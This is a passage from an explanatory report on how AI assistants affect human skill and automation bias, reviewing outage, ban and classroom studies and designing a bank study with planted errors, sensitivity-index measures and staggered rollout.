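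Repetition could help analysts keep their skills, but it could also lead them to approve a model's output out of habit. Practice beyond first mastery protects against forgetting, and first-line security analysts get plenty of it from handling similar alerts every day. An intelligence analyst who writes about a coup once in several years gets much less practice and might lose the skill sooner, although unfamiliar cases also give her less opportunity to fall into habitual approval. No study has compared the two effects.

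The biggest difference is how much of the work the AI does. The colonoscopy software left doctors most of the task to practise, whereas the Companion searched the records, weighed the results and wrote the report. The colonoscopy results, whether reassuring or worrying, are therefore weak evidence about analysts who work this way. If skill fades through lack of practice, it should fade more when an AI takes over the search and the reasoning than when it only marks possible polyps. The accounting firm, whose software produced a finished report, is a closer precedent. The analysts at eSentire were more like the doctors, because they still had to notice what was odd and decide what to ask.

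A written argument gives an analyst more to check than a box does, because she can open the documents it cites, but it doesn't reveal which documents the assistant overlooked. Reasons can also make a wrong answer more convincing. One participant interviewed by Thurner and colleagues pointed out that a language model can offer sound reasoning even when it is wrong. The most relevant medical result for analysts who receive written advice is probably the trial in Pakistan, in which physicians trained in using AI still reasoned markedly worse after reading flawed recommendations. The trial lasted 75 minutes, so it supports a worry about automation bias but provides no evidence about loss of skill over years.

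Second opinions may also catch fewer errors in AI-assisted analysis than in mammography, where two radiologists who read the same image separately can catch each other's oversights. Analysts who both start from the same AI draft are likely to overlook the same missing document, and so is a supervisor who asks the AI to check their work. A bank or an agency could keep some of the benefit of a second opinion by having the second analyst read the evidence before seeing the draft.

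## What people can do when a generative assistant is taken away

Workplace assistants built on language models sometimes break down, and in 2023 ChatGPT was unavailable in one country for four weeks. Such events are natural experiments in how people manage without a tool they are used to, because people lose access for reasons unrelated to themselves. Researchers have also done this deliberately, by giving people an assistant and then removing it.

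### Customer-support staff during outages

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support chat staff at a large business software company. An assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model, followed each chat and suggested replies, which staff could use, edit or ignore. With its help, staff resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least skilled resolved about 30% more. New staff with the assistant did as well after two months as staff without it did after more than six.

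These figures describe assisted performance, so they could mean that staff were learning or only that they were getting help. To distinguish the two, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the length of chats during major outages of the assistant with their length before staff had it. Outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's test crashed the system, and the share of chats without any suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%. Chats during outages were 15–25% shorter than before the assistant arrived, which suggests that staff had learned. Chats should have returned to their old length if staff had learned nothing, and taken even longer if they had lost skill.

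This gain took time to appear. Staff who lost the assistant after one month were not much faster than they had been before they got it, but those who lost it after three months were. The gain was also limited to people who had followed many of the assistant's suggestions in their first month. Those who had mostly ignored them were no faster during outages, even after long access. Ordinary experience on the job is therefore an unlikely explanation, because it should have made both groups faster.

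The size of the gain is uncertain because outages were rare. Chats were only 10–15% shorter than before when the assistant was working, which is a smaller drop than during outages. Chance, or easier questions from customers during outages, is a more plausible explanation for this difference than people working faster without the assistant. The researchers also had no record of whether each chat solved the customer's problem, so the shorter chats may have been worse ones. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found that an AI assistant improved conversations with customers but not how well staff resolved customers' problems.

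The support staff also kept practising, because they regularly handled chats without suggestions and, on average, followed only 38% of the suggestions they did get. Brynjolfsson and colleagues split the outage results by how closely people followed the suggestions, not by experience, so the results don't show whether veterans gained or lost skill.

The same records provide a rare measurement of reliance on a language model over several months, and they show that reliance increased. The third of staff who followed the fewest suggestions at first, under 20%, had raised that share by more than half by the fifth month. People with over a year in the job started out more sceptical than newcomers, following 30% of suggestions compared with 37%, but caught up within five months. The most skilled staff increased their use as quickly as everyone else, although the assistant slightly lowered the quality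 of their chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been relying on it too much. But nobody checked which suggestions were wrong, so the increase can't be counted as automation bias.

A support worker who tries a suggested reply sees within seconds how the customer reacts. A bank analyst who accepts an assistant's account of who owns a shipping firm gets no such feedback, so she may learn much less from following the assistant.

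### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that ChatGPT broke privacy law, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy until 28 April. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, used the ban to study financial analysts who forecast companies' earnings. They compared analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian companies. News about a company should affect both groups, but only the analysts in Italy had lost ChatGPT.

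During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, analysts there issued fewer forecasts than analysts in other countries, and their reports showed fewer signs of AI-written text. The effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports had looked more like AI output, which supports the idea that losing ChatGPT was responsible. The ban also made forecasts less accurate.

An earlier version of the paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), covers 177 analysts and 112 companies. About a third of the analysts worked in Italy, judging by the country codes of their office phones. The likelihood that the Italian group issued at least one forecast for a given company in a given month fell by 10.9% relative to the foreign group. The number of forecasts per analyst fell by a small amount, 0.14 a month, or about a tenth of a standard deviation.

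A drop like this shows that analysts depended on the tool, but they need not have lost any skill. Three things can contribute to it:

fall in output = help the tool was giving + skill lost while using it + temporary cost of switching back

Suppose the bank analyst finished ten files a week before she had an assistant and fifteen with it. If the assistant goes offline and she finishes ten, her output has fallen by a third but she is as capable as before. If she finishes only seven, she may have lost skill, or she may have spent two days recovering her passwords for the ownership registers. Comparing her output with her own record from before the assistant excludes the drop that comes only from losing its help. To distinguish lost skill from a temporary disruption, researchers have to watch her for longer and see whether she recovers quickly.

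Bertomeu's comparison can't remove the first term, because the earlier version compares the ban period with January to March 2023, when ChatGPT was already available. The outage study could remove it, because it had records of the same staff from before the assistant. Lost skill is also an unlikely explanation in Italy. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so even the earliest adopters had used it for only four months when the ban began. At the rate of decay described earlier, four months without any practice would lower accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation, and these analysts had surely not stopped forecasting.

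Some analysts may also have postponed forecasts that were not urgent, because people widely expected ChatGPT to return, although nobody knew when. Bertomeu and colleagues could not tell whether analysts used ChatGPT to digest information or to write up forecasts they had already made. If they used it mainly for writing, the fall in the number of forecasts is weak evidence about their judgement. But some analysts probably got around the ban with a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country, so a complete loss of access could have a larger effect than the one measured.

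Programmers reacted differently to the same ban. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy and three nearby countries. In the first two working days of the ban, less experienced users in Italy became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day, and the quality of their work rose. The effect then shrank. Experienced users produced about as much as before, apart from a small decline in routine tasks such as debugging.

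A tool can therefore hinder the people who use it. ChatGPT in early 2023 often wrote faulty code, and a beginner could lose hours trying to repair it. Coding models have since improved so much that a ban today would probably have the opposite effect on beginners. The study also compared only four working days with the same weekdays the week before, and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a competing AI tool.

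### Experiments that remove the assistant

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, randomly assigned access to an AI assistant in mathematics lessons at a large high school in Turkey, then tested all the pupils without it. Nearly 1,000 pupils took part in four 90-minute sessions during autumn 2023, according to PsyPost. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor, which had instructions meant to protect learning.

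An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than without AI. When pupils later took an exam without AI, those who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than the textbook group, which had never had AI. This is a relative difference, so an average of 60 points in the textbook group would correspond to about 50 in the GPT Base group. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this harm.

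The pupils were learning the material for the first time, so the result is a small-scale example of never-skilling. It also shows that assisted performance is a poor measure of learning, since pupils with GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice scores but did no better than the textbook group in the exam.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found something similar among working programmers. They gave 52 people up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half could ask GPT-4o for help, and it could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

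The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67% (InfoQ, 2026). Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group was not significantly faster. The score gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. Anthropic, whose researchers were involved in the trial, sells coding assistants, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

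More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although InfoQ describes them as mostly junior. People without AI scored higher at every level of experience. This suggests that never-skilling can also affect experienced professionals when they have to learn something new. A veteran bank analyst who meets a new type of offshore trust might let the assistant explain it and never learn how such trusts hide their owners. The trial does not show that she would forget how to trace the owners of older types, because it did not test skills that the programmers already had.

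People can also depend on AI for work they could not do alone. Shen and Tamkin describe a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training did data science tasks with AI. Their new abilities disappeared when the AI was taken away, and Wiles and colleagues compared the tool to an exoskeleton. The consultants had lost none of their original skills, but a manager who judged them by their assisted work could easily have mistaken them for data scientists.

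Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested the effects of only 10–15 minutes of AI use. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments, two with fractions and one with reading comprehension. Some participants could use GPT-5 while they worked, and in the fraction experiments it had been given the correct answers. They then lost access without warning and were given three more problems to do alone. The control group worked without AI throughout.

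| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, control group | Solved alone, after AI | Skipped, control group | Skipped, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is inflated. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this filter by copying answers, so they excluded 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. In the second experiment, they fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

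People don't forget fractions in ten minutes, so the gap isn't deskilling. Some of it is reduced effort. In all three experiments, the extra skipped problems could account for about half of the gap, though people might have got some of those wrong anyway. Participants earned the same amount whether or not they answered correctly, so they had little reason to keep trying after losing the assistant. The control group had also just practised on a dozen or so problems without help, so it was better warmed up. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison. They tested people immediately and don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

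Control participants who cheated could have widened the gap in Liu's experiments, though it is unknown whether any did. Participants worked online, and the researchers asked the control group not to use AI. A control participant who already has ChatGPT open in another window still has it for the final problems, while someone in the AI group loses the assistant they were given without warning and may not have a replacement ready. In two early trial runs of their own experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that between a quarter and a third of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, so they switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

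In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with or without ChatGPT over four months. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a tool to help people reflect on their AI use, summarises the results. ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. These effects lingered when they later wrote without ChatGPT.

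*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that only 18 of the 54 people took part in the last session, so the evidence for lingering effects comes from at most 18 people. The two thirds who were missing may also have differed from those who stayed. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative interpretation. Weak connectivity is a sign of lower engagement, and a person can put less thought into an essay without having become a worse writer. If the effect is real, it looks more like a habit of making less effort that outlasts a single session than like a loss of skill.

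*PAUSE* cites a 2026 analysis of students' use of tutoring software, covering 3.2 million interactions over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI can easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. Many other things changed for students during those ten years, including the pandemic, but there is no obvious reason why those changes would have most affected the problems that suit AI. This is another case of never-skilling, and it suggests that the harm seen in short experiments can last.

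None of these studies followed experienced analysts for years. Pedersen and colleagues' colonoscopy trial in Norway, separate from the Polish study, comes closer in one respect because experienced doctors used AI at work for months and then lost it. However, that software only marked polyps and did not write or reason.

### Why some people learned and others did not

The support staff who followed the assistant most closely learned the most, while pupils and programmers who let AI do the work learned the least. This may be because the assistant left the support staff more to do. They still had to conduct the conversation, and they could see from the customer's reaction whether a suggested reply had worked. GPT-4o could do the whole programming task, including fixing the errors that would have taught people how Trio works.

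Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of people in the AI group and sorted them by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and repair their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
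| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Weighted by group size, the first three groups averaged about 33% and the last three about 69%. The 12 people who used AI to understand the task therefore did roughly as well as those without AI, who averaged 67%. They did not take much longer than the people who handed the whole task to the assistant, and they were faster than those who kept asking it to fix problems.

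Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in their second experiment. The 61% of participants with AI who said they had used it mainly to get answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, close to the control group's 77%. These three groups, and a small group who had AI but reported not using it, had scored similarly before the AI appeared.

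The researchers did not assign people to a way of using AI in either experiment. People who ask for explanations may be more curious or determined, and might have scored higher anyway. Liu's pretest makes a difference in arithmetic skill less likely, but its three easy problems can't measure persistence. The comparison between GPT Base and GPT Tutor is stronger evidence because the researchers decided which pupils got which tool. It suggests that an assistant does less harm when it guides people than when it gives them answers.

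The bank analyst could use her assistant in any of these ways. If it drafts the page and she asks which register supports each statement, her approach resembles that of the two programmers who scored 86%, though two people are too few to base a policy on. If she sends the page back with "check this again" until it looks right, she is more like the four who scored 24%. This takes the most time, so it may look conscientious to her supervisor. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents than from a chat window, because users of agents don't have to think of questions to ask.

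### A remedy that leaves the answers available

A tool that refuses to give answers protects learning only if people keep using it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reviews research finding that when a tutor withholds answers, students can open another chatbot, and weaker students may lose motivation or become more dependent. Withholding answers is even harder to justify at work, because employers buy assistants so that staff can get finished work from them. Maier and colleagues therefore left the answers available and tried to change how often people asked for them.

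In August 2026, researchers had 704 people in the United Kingdom practise ten fraction problems and then solve six without AI. One group had no AI at any point. The other four practised with an assistant that gave guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the complete answer. After each problem, two of these four groups received a short message describing how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice and what to pay attention to next, without telling them how much help to ask for. The researchers call this metacognitive feedback because it is meant to make people think about their own thinking. In two groups, one of which also got the feedback, a correct answer earned ten points if people had received only guidance, five if they had received an intermediate result and one if they had received the full answer.

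| Group | Practice problems on which people requested the full answer | Later test problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone requested a full answer (odds ratio 0.47). It also raised scores on the unaided test. With the groups pooled, people who had feedback solved about 66% of the problems, compared with 60% for people who had AI but no feedback (odds ratio 1.51, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 2.33). The interval just includes 1, the value for no effect, so the result is statistically significant only because the researchers had committed in advance to test only for an improvement.

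The feedback seems to have worked by breaking a habit of asking for full answers. About the same share of people asked for at least one, 38% with feedback alone and 39% with neither feedback nor points. But people who had just requested one did so again on the next problem 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without it. People given feedback did not become noticeably better at predicting their own scores, so it may have changed their behavior without improving how well they judged their own ability.

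People who would lose points for requesting answers scored no better on tests. They used the assistant less overall, but most of their requests were still for full answers. An employer who rewards analysts just for using AI less could get a similar result, with analysts giving up useful explanations along with harmful shortcuts.

Even the feedback only brought people back to about the level of those who had practised without AI. There was also little harm to repair, since the group with AI alone scored only 3 points below the group without it. That difference could easily be chance, though the data don't rule out a loss as large as the 6 points in Liu's second experiment. Maier and colleagues think that having to ask explicitly for the answer already discouraged people from doing so. Fewer than 40% of those with AI alone ever asked for it, whereas 61% of Liu's participants used their assistant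 mainly for answers. An ordinary assistant at work is closer to the one in Liu's experiment, because it produces a finished page by default.

Feedback of this kind would be easy to add to the bank's assistant, which could show the analyst that she had opened none of the registers behind her last twelve files. It is harder to predict whether she would respond like Maier's participants. They had come to practise, and the researchers had told them that a test without AI would follow. The analyst has a queue of files to clear and no test to prepare for, so she might take the same message as proof that the assistant was saving her time.

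## How to track analysts' judgement while the models keep changing

A bank can collect a baseline of its analysts' unaided work only before they all start using an AI assistant. Comparing heavy users with light ones later does not replace that baseline. Gan and Gan outline a study that would start early enough to collect it. A hypothetical bank with 40 analysts, in eight teams of five, could run an extended version of the study.

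### A baseline and a staggered start

For the first six months nobody has the assistant, and all 40 analysts take two tests without AI. They take two because people usually score higher when they retake a test, and with only one early test that gain could later hide a loss of skill. Someone has to supervise the tests, because analysts who are used to public chatbots may otherwise use them, as some of Shen and Tamkin's participants did in trial runs.

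The bank then draws lots to decide which teams get the assistant first.

| Teams | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Months 13–18 | Months 19–24 | Months 25–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | – | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant |
| 3 and 4 | – | – | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant |
| 5 and 6 | – | – | – | Assistant | Assistant |
| 7 and 8 | – | – | – | – | Assistant |

Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge design, because the periods with the tool form a staircase. Every team eventually gets the assistant, and each serves as a comparison group while it waits. Suppose the bank increases everyone's workload in the second year. By month 18, unaided scores have fallen by 9 points in teams 1 and 2 and by 5 points in teams 7 and 8, which are still waiting. The assistant can account for about 4 of the 9 points. With only a before-and-after comparison, the bank would have attributed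 all 9 to the assistant.

For the same reason, Gan and Gan want the analysis to adjust for calendar time. The share of teams with the tool rises month by month, so anything else that changes over those months can look like an effect of the tool. They would also randomise whole groups of teams instead of individuals, because an analyst without the assistant can easily borrow a colleague's.

The design is limited for studying slow effects, because at the end of month 24 the first users have had the assistant for only 18 months, and after that everyone has it. In year five the bank could still compare teams with slightly longer and slightly shorter use, but not users with non-users. Longer steps would help, but some teams would have to wait years for the assistant.

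### Planted errors in daily work

To measure automation bias, the bank plants errors in some of the assistant's pages. Two senior analysts check a file in full, and a researcher then alters the assistant's page before it reaches the queue. On some pages the researcher removes an owner listed in the register, to test for errors of omission, and on others falsely identifies a customer as a sanctioned namesake, to test for errors of commission. After the analyst signs the page, the software stops it and restores the correct version before anyone acts on it.

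Planting only one error per 100 files keeps the work realistic. If the assistant is already wrong in one file in 50, the share of faulty pages rises only from 2% to 3%, compared with 30% or more in most of the laboratory experiments. Once all 40 analysts have the assistant and each finishes 15 files a week for 46 weeks, they will complete 27,600 files a year, 276 of them with planted errors. If the analysts accept 36% of those errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 42%, which is precise enough to follow the bank as a whole from year to year. Each analyst meets only about seven planted errors a year, far too few to judge individual performance, so managers should not use the results to rank people.

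Gan and Gan point out that planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. If the researcher plants misspelt names but the assistant's real weakness is outdated registers, the bank will get a reassuring score that doesn't measure whether analysts catch errors from those registers. The record should also include correct pages that analysts wrongly reject, because an analyst who queries everything would catch every planted error.

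Deciding when to tell analysts what they missed is harder. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people consulted a language model that kept giving bad advice. Among people who were confident in their own answers and got no feedback, the model still changed their minds 44% of the time in the final trials. With feedback on the model's failures, the figure was 21%, which was not significantly above chance. A researcher who reveals each planted error straight away can therefore also reduce the over-reliance she wants to measure.

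The bank could tell all analysts at the start that some pages will contain planted errors, without saying which, and give them their results every six months. This warning may make them more careful. Because it applies throughout, it should distort measurements of how their judgement changes over time less than measurements of how good it is at any one point. Another option is to give immediate feedback to a randomly chosen half of the teams, which would also test whether feedback works on real files.

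### Unaided tests and the sensitivity index

Planted errors show how analysts work with the assistant. The bank measures their skill by testing them without it every six months, on cases they have not seen before. Independent experts have settled the correct answers to these cases.

The score has to take account of false alarms. Gan and Gan use the sensitivity index from signal detection theory, which measures how well someone tells bad cases from good ones:

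d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of bad files that the analyst flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good files that she flags. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is −1.645. Someone who flags good and bad files equally often has a d′ of 0.

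Gan and Gan illustrate this with a simulated organisation whose reviewers normally work with an automated checker. Without the checker, they detect 50.0% of errors and raise false alarms on 5% of good cases, so d′ = 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. With it, they detect 91.1% of errors at the same false-alarm rate, so d′ = 1.348 − (−1.645) = 2.993.

The index, d′, can distinguish a loss of skill from a growing reluctance to flag files. Suppose an analyst flags 70% of bad files and 20% of good ones at the start, and 50% of bad files and 9% of good ones three years later. Her d′ has barely moved, from 1.37 to 1.34, so she can tell good files from bad ones about as well as before. The 20-point drop in her hit rate, which could be mistaken for serious deskilling, mostly reflects that she now wants more evidence before she flags a file. The bank may still have to address this, but more practice at reading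 registers is unlikely to fix it.

In Gan and Gan's model, the squares of d′ add up when the sources of evidence are independent. The simulated reviewers' squared d′ is 1.645² = 2.71 alone and 2.993² = 8.96 with the checker, so the checker contributes 6.25. The organisation can also score the checker by itself on the same cases to see how much it could contribute. Suppose the checker alone again scores 6.25, but reviewers who use it detect only 83% of errors. Their squared d′ is then 6.75, so they gain only 4.05 of the possible 6.25. The other 2.2 is lost partly because reviewers defer to the checker when it is wrong, and partly because they and the checker overlook some of the same errors.

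This calculation suits a checker that reports a graded score. A bank assistant produces a written page with a risk rating, which loses some information, so part of any shortfall would come from the format rather than the analysts. The planted errors measure automation bias more directly.

### How many cases a test needs

Gan and Gan calculate that d′ has a standard error of about 0.25 in a test with 100 bad and 100 good files, so an analyst whose true value is 1.645 could easily score anything from 1.2 to 2.1. Most of this uncertainty comes from the good files, because a false-alarm rate of 5% means only about five false alarms in 100 files. Increasing the number of good files to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16.

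Such a test can distinguish the simulated reviewers, who have a squared d′ of 2.71, from people who could detect 90% of errors alone, who would have 8.56. It can't detect a loss of 0.37 in squared d′ over one period, which is Gan and Gan's example of a small decline. If the period is a year, d′ falls from 1.645 to 1.53, and the detection rate from 50% to about 45%. That drop of 0.12 in d′ is much smaller than the standard error of the difference between two such tests, which is about 0.35.

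A loss of 0.37 is 15% of what the simulated reviewers know beyond an untrained person. The table shows the chance of detecting the loss, at the usual 5% threshold, if it continues at 15% a year.

| Comparison | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst, before and after | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| Average of 40 analysts, before and after | 56% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 20 analysts with the assistant against 20 without it | 18% | 52% | 83% |

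After a year, the chance of detecting a loss of skill in one analyst is barely above the 5% false-positive rate. Averaging over all 40 analysts works much better, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the assistant's effect from that of everything else that happened at the bank. A comparison with analysts who are still waiting for the assistant can, but its standard error is twice as large. Four banks of this size would have to pool their results to raise the chances in the last row to those in the row above. These figures all assume that analysts lose skill at the same rate, and the chances would be lower if the rates differed.

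The tests also take time. An analyst who completes ten files a week without AI would need 20 weeks to complete 200, so the bank needs shorter items, such as a few pages from a register and a question about who controls the company. At five minutes each, 200 items take about 17 hours. But short items don't test whether the analyst would decide to look for the register, which is where errors of omission begin, so each test should also include a few complete files.

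Sometimes researchers have only a success rate, as in the colonoscopy studies. The number of cases they need in each period is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates before and after, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the change. For a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, the one reported in Poland, this gives 7.85 × 0.377 ÷ 0.0036, or about 822. A slightly more exact formula gives 825.

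That figure is too low because cases from the same analyst are not independent. An analyst may have a bad half-year because of illness or a difficult manager, which can affect many of her cases. To correct for this, researchers multiply the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per analyst and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from such good and bad spells. With 41 cases per analyst and a ρ of only 0.02, the factor is 1.8. The study then needs about 1,485 cases in each period, or 36 analysts instead of 20.

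If the bank has only 20 analysts, giving each of them 80% more cases won't make up the difference, because further cases from the same person in the same bad spell add little new information. Each analyst would need about 231 cases, or 4,620 in total. Recruiting more analysts is usually a better use of money.

### Practice records and a recovery phase

Two analysts with the same assistant can get very different amounts of practice. One may read the registers and then compare her conclusion with the assistant's page, while the other edits the page. Gan and Gan want researchers to record people's actual practice and training rather than infer them from job titles or attendance lists. The bank's software could log which documents an analyst opened, whether she entered her own rating before seeing the assistant's, and which files she worked through alone.

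With these records and repeated tests, researchers can estimate how much skill survives from one test to the next and how much practice adds:

skill at the next test = survival rate × skill now + gain from practice and training

Skill here means squared d′ above the level of an untrained person. Noisy tests can make skill seem to fade much faster than it does. Suppose 85% of analysts' skill survives each year, but a third of the variation between their scores is due to chance. An ordinary regression would then put survival at about 57%, making a yearly loss of 15% look like 43%. To correct for this, Gan and Gan split each test in half, score the halves separately and use one to correct for the noise in the other.

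In the last phase of the study, the bank switches the assistant off for two weeks in two teams at a time. The analysts take a short test on the first morning, on the third day and at the end. Scores that return to the baseline by the third day would suggest reduced effort, while scores that are still low after two weeks would suggest lost skill. Teams 7 and 8 should take the same series of tests just before they get the assistant, to show how much people improve just from the practice of taking them.

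A planned interruption gives clearer evidence than an accidental one. Gan and Gan warn that a system change or an unusually difficult task can cause both an outage and poor performance, so analysts may perform poorly during an outage even if they haven't lost any skill. The bank also learns from a planned interruption whether its analysts could cope until the assistant returned or trained help arrived.

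### When the assistant changes during the study

Over 30 months, the supplier will probably replace the model several times. Suppose analysts accept 30% of the assistant's errors soon after they get it and 56% about a year and a half later. Either they have become more trusting, or the errors that the newer models still make are harder to spot.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how new users respond to the new model's errors and how experienced users respond to the old model's. Analysts in month 7 could not be tested on a model that did not exist yet, but because the rollout was staggered, there are still new users in month 26. Teams 7 and 8 have only just received the assistant, while teams 1 and 2 have used it for more than a year and a half. The order of the rollout was drawn by lot, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Both groups review the same saved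 pages, some with real errors by the month-7 model and some with real errors by the current one. The invented results below show the share of errors each group accepts.

| | Old model's errors | New model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| New users | 30% | 42% |
| Experienced users | 38% | 56% |

The bank's ordinary records would contain only the 30% and the 56%, a rise of 26 points. The other two cells make it possible to divide that rise:

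56 − 30 = 8 + 12 + 6

Experienced users accept 8 percentage points more of the old model's errors than new users do. Both groups see the same errors, so the difference must come from the analysts. New users accept 12 points more of the new model's errors than of the old model's, so the errors have become more convincing. Experienced users accept another 6 points of the new model's errors on top of these two differences, perhaps because people who have stopped checking closely still notice crude mistakes but miss subtle ones.

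The 8 points could reflect either trust or lost skill. If experienced users also do worse on the unaided test, lost skill is at least part of the explanation. If their d′ has not fallen, they probably can still spot the errors but have stopped looking for them.

**Frozen models.** The bank could keep one group of analysts on the original model for the whole study, so that any change in how they handle its errors must come from something other than the model. People's opinion of a chatbot can shift as they use it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every condition came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful over several sessions. But a frozen model is hard to maintain, because suppliers withdraw old versions and few managers would keep ten analysts on a tool that is two years out of date. Saved pages are an easier substitute, though they can't reproduce a conversation with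 follow-up questions from the analyst.

The unaided tests also need a fixed set of items, because otherwise a harder set of cases could look like a decline in skill. The bank can build an anchor set of 1,000 short items, with unchanging documents and answers, and divide it into five versions of the test. Eight analysts take each version at each sitting, and each analyst gets a new version every time, so nobody sees an item twice in five tests. The anchor set will become dated as criminals find new ways to hide ownership, so each test also needs some current cases, which the researchers score separately.

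For every file, the software should log the model version, the hidden instructions the model received and the databases it could search. The bank's IT department may change the instructions or databases without telling anyone. If acceptance of planted errors jumps in March, the log will show whether the assistant changed in February.

### A better model can make the team worse

An update can also do harm by invalidating what analysts have learned about the assistant's weaknesses. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with a game of 150 rounds. Online workers decided whether objects were defective, and an AI recommended an answer each time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the correct answer computed for them, which earned nothing. The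 AI was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its recommendation would also earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

After 75 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. Players did better if the update only removed errors, so that the AI failed only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. If the update also introduced new errors, they at first did worse than players who had kept the less accurate AI, but recovered once they had learned the new error pattern. They learned it from feedback after every round, which analysts rarely get, so the disruption at the bank could last much longer.

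Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. Suppose the bank's old model handles 90 of 100 files correctly, and the analyst, who knows its habits, catches eight of its ten errors and misses two. The new model handles 95 files correctly, including 86 of the original 90, so its compatibility is 86 ÷ 90, or about 96%. One of its five errors is of a kind she knows, and she catches it. The other four are in files the old model handled correctly, and she misses them all. She now misses twice as many errors, although the model has improved and her skill has not changed.

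Real updates can be far less compatible. Bansal and colleagues trained a model on 200 cases to predict deaths in hospital, then retrained it on 5,000. The new version was more accurate overall, but it was correct on only 40% of the cases that the earlier version had got right.

Users may not adjust their trust on their own when a model changes. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues, who found that people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse, and by Pareek and colleagues, who found that even a simple notice of an update can help to repair trust after failures. The bank should therefore log when it told analysts about each update, and plant errors both in the first week after the update and a couple of months later. If errors get through only in the first week, the analysts are relearning the model's weaknesses. A bank that checks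 only once a year, and does so in that week, may mistake this temporary disruption for a lasting decline.

Researchers can also ask analysts what they believe about the assistant. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues for tracking how users' mental models of a chatbot develop over time. Twice a year, researchers could ask analysts to predict which of 20 kinds of file the assistant handles badly, then compare the predictions with its actual record.

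### Refusals, departures and fairness

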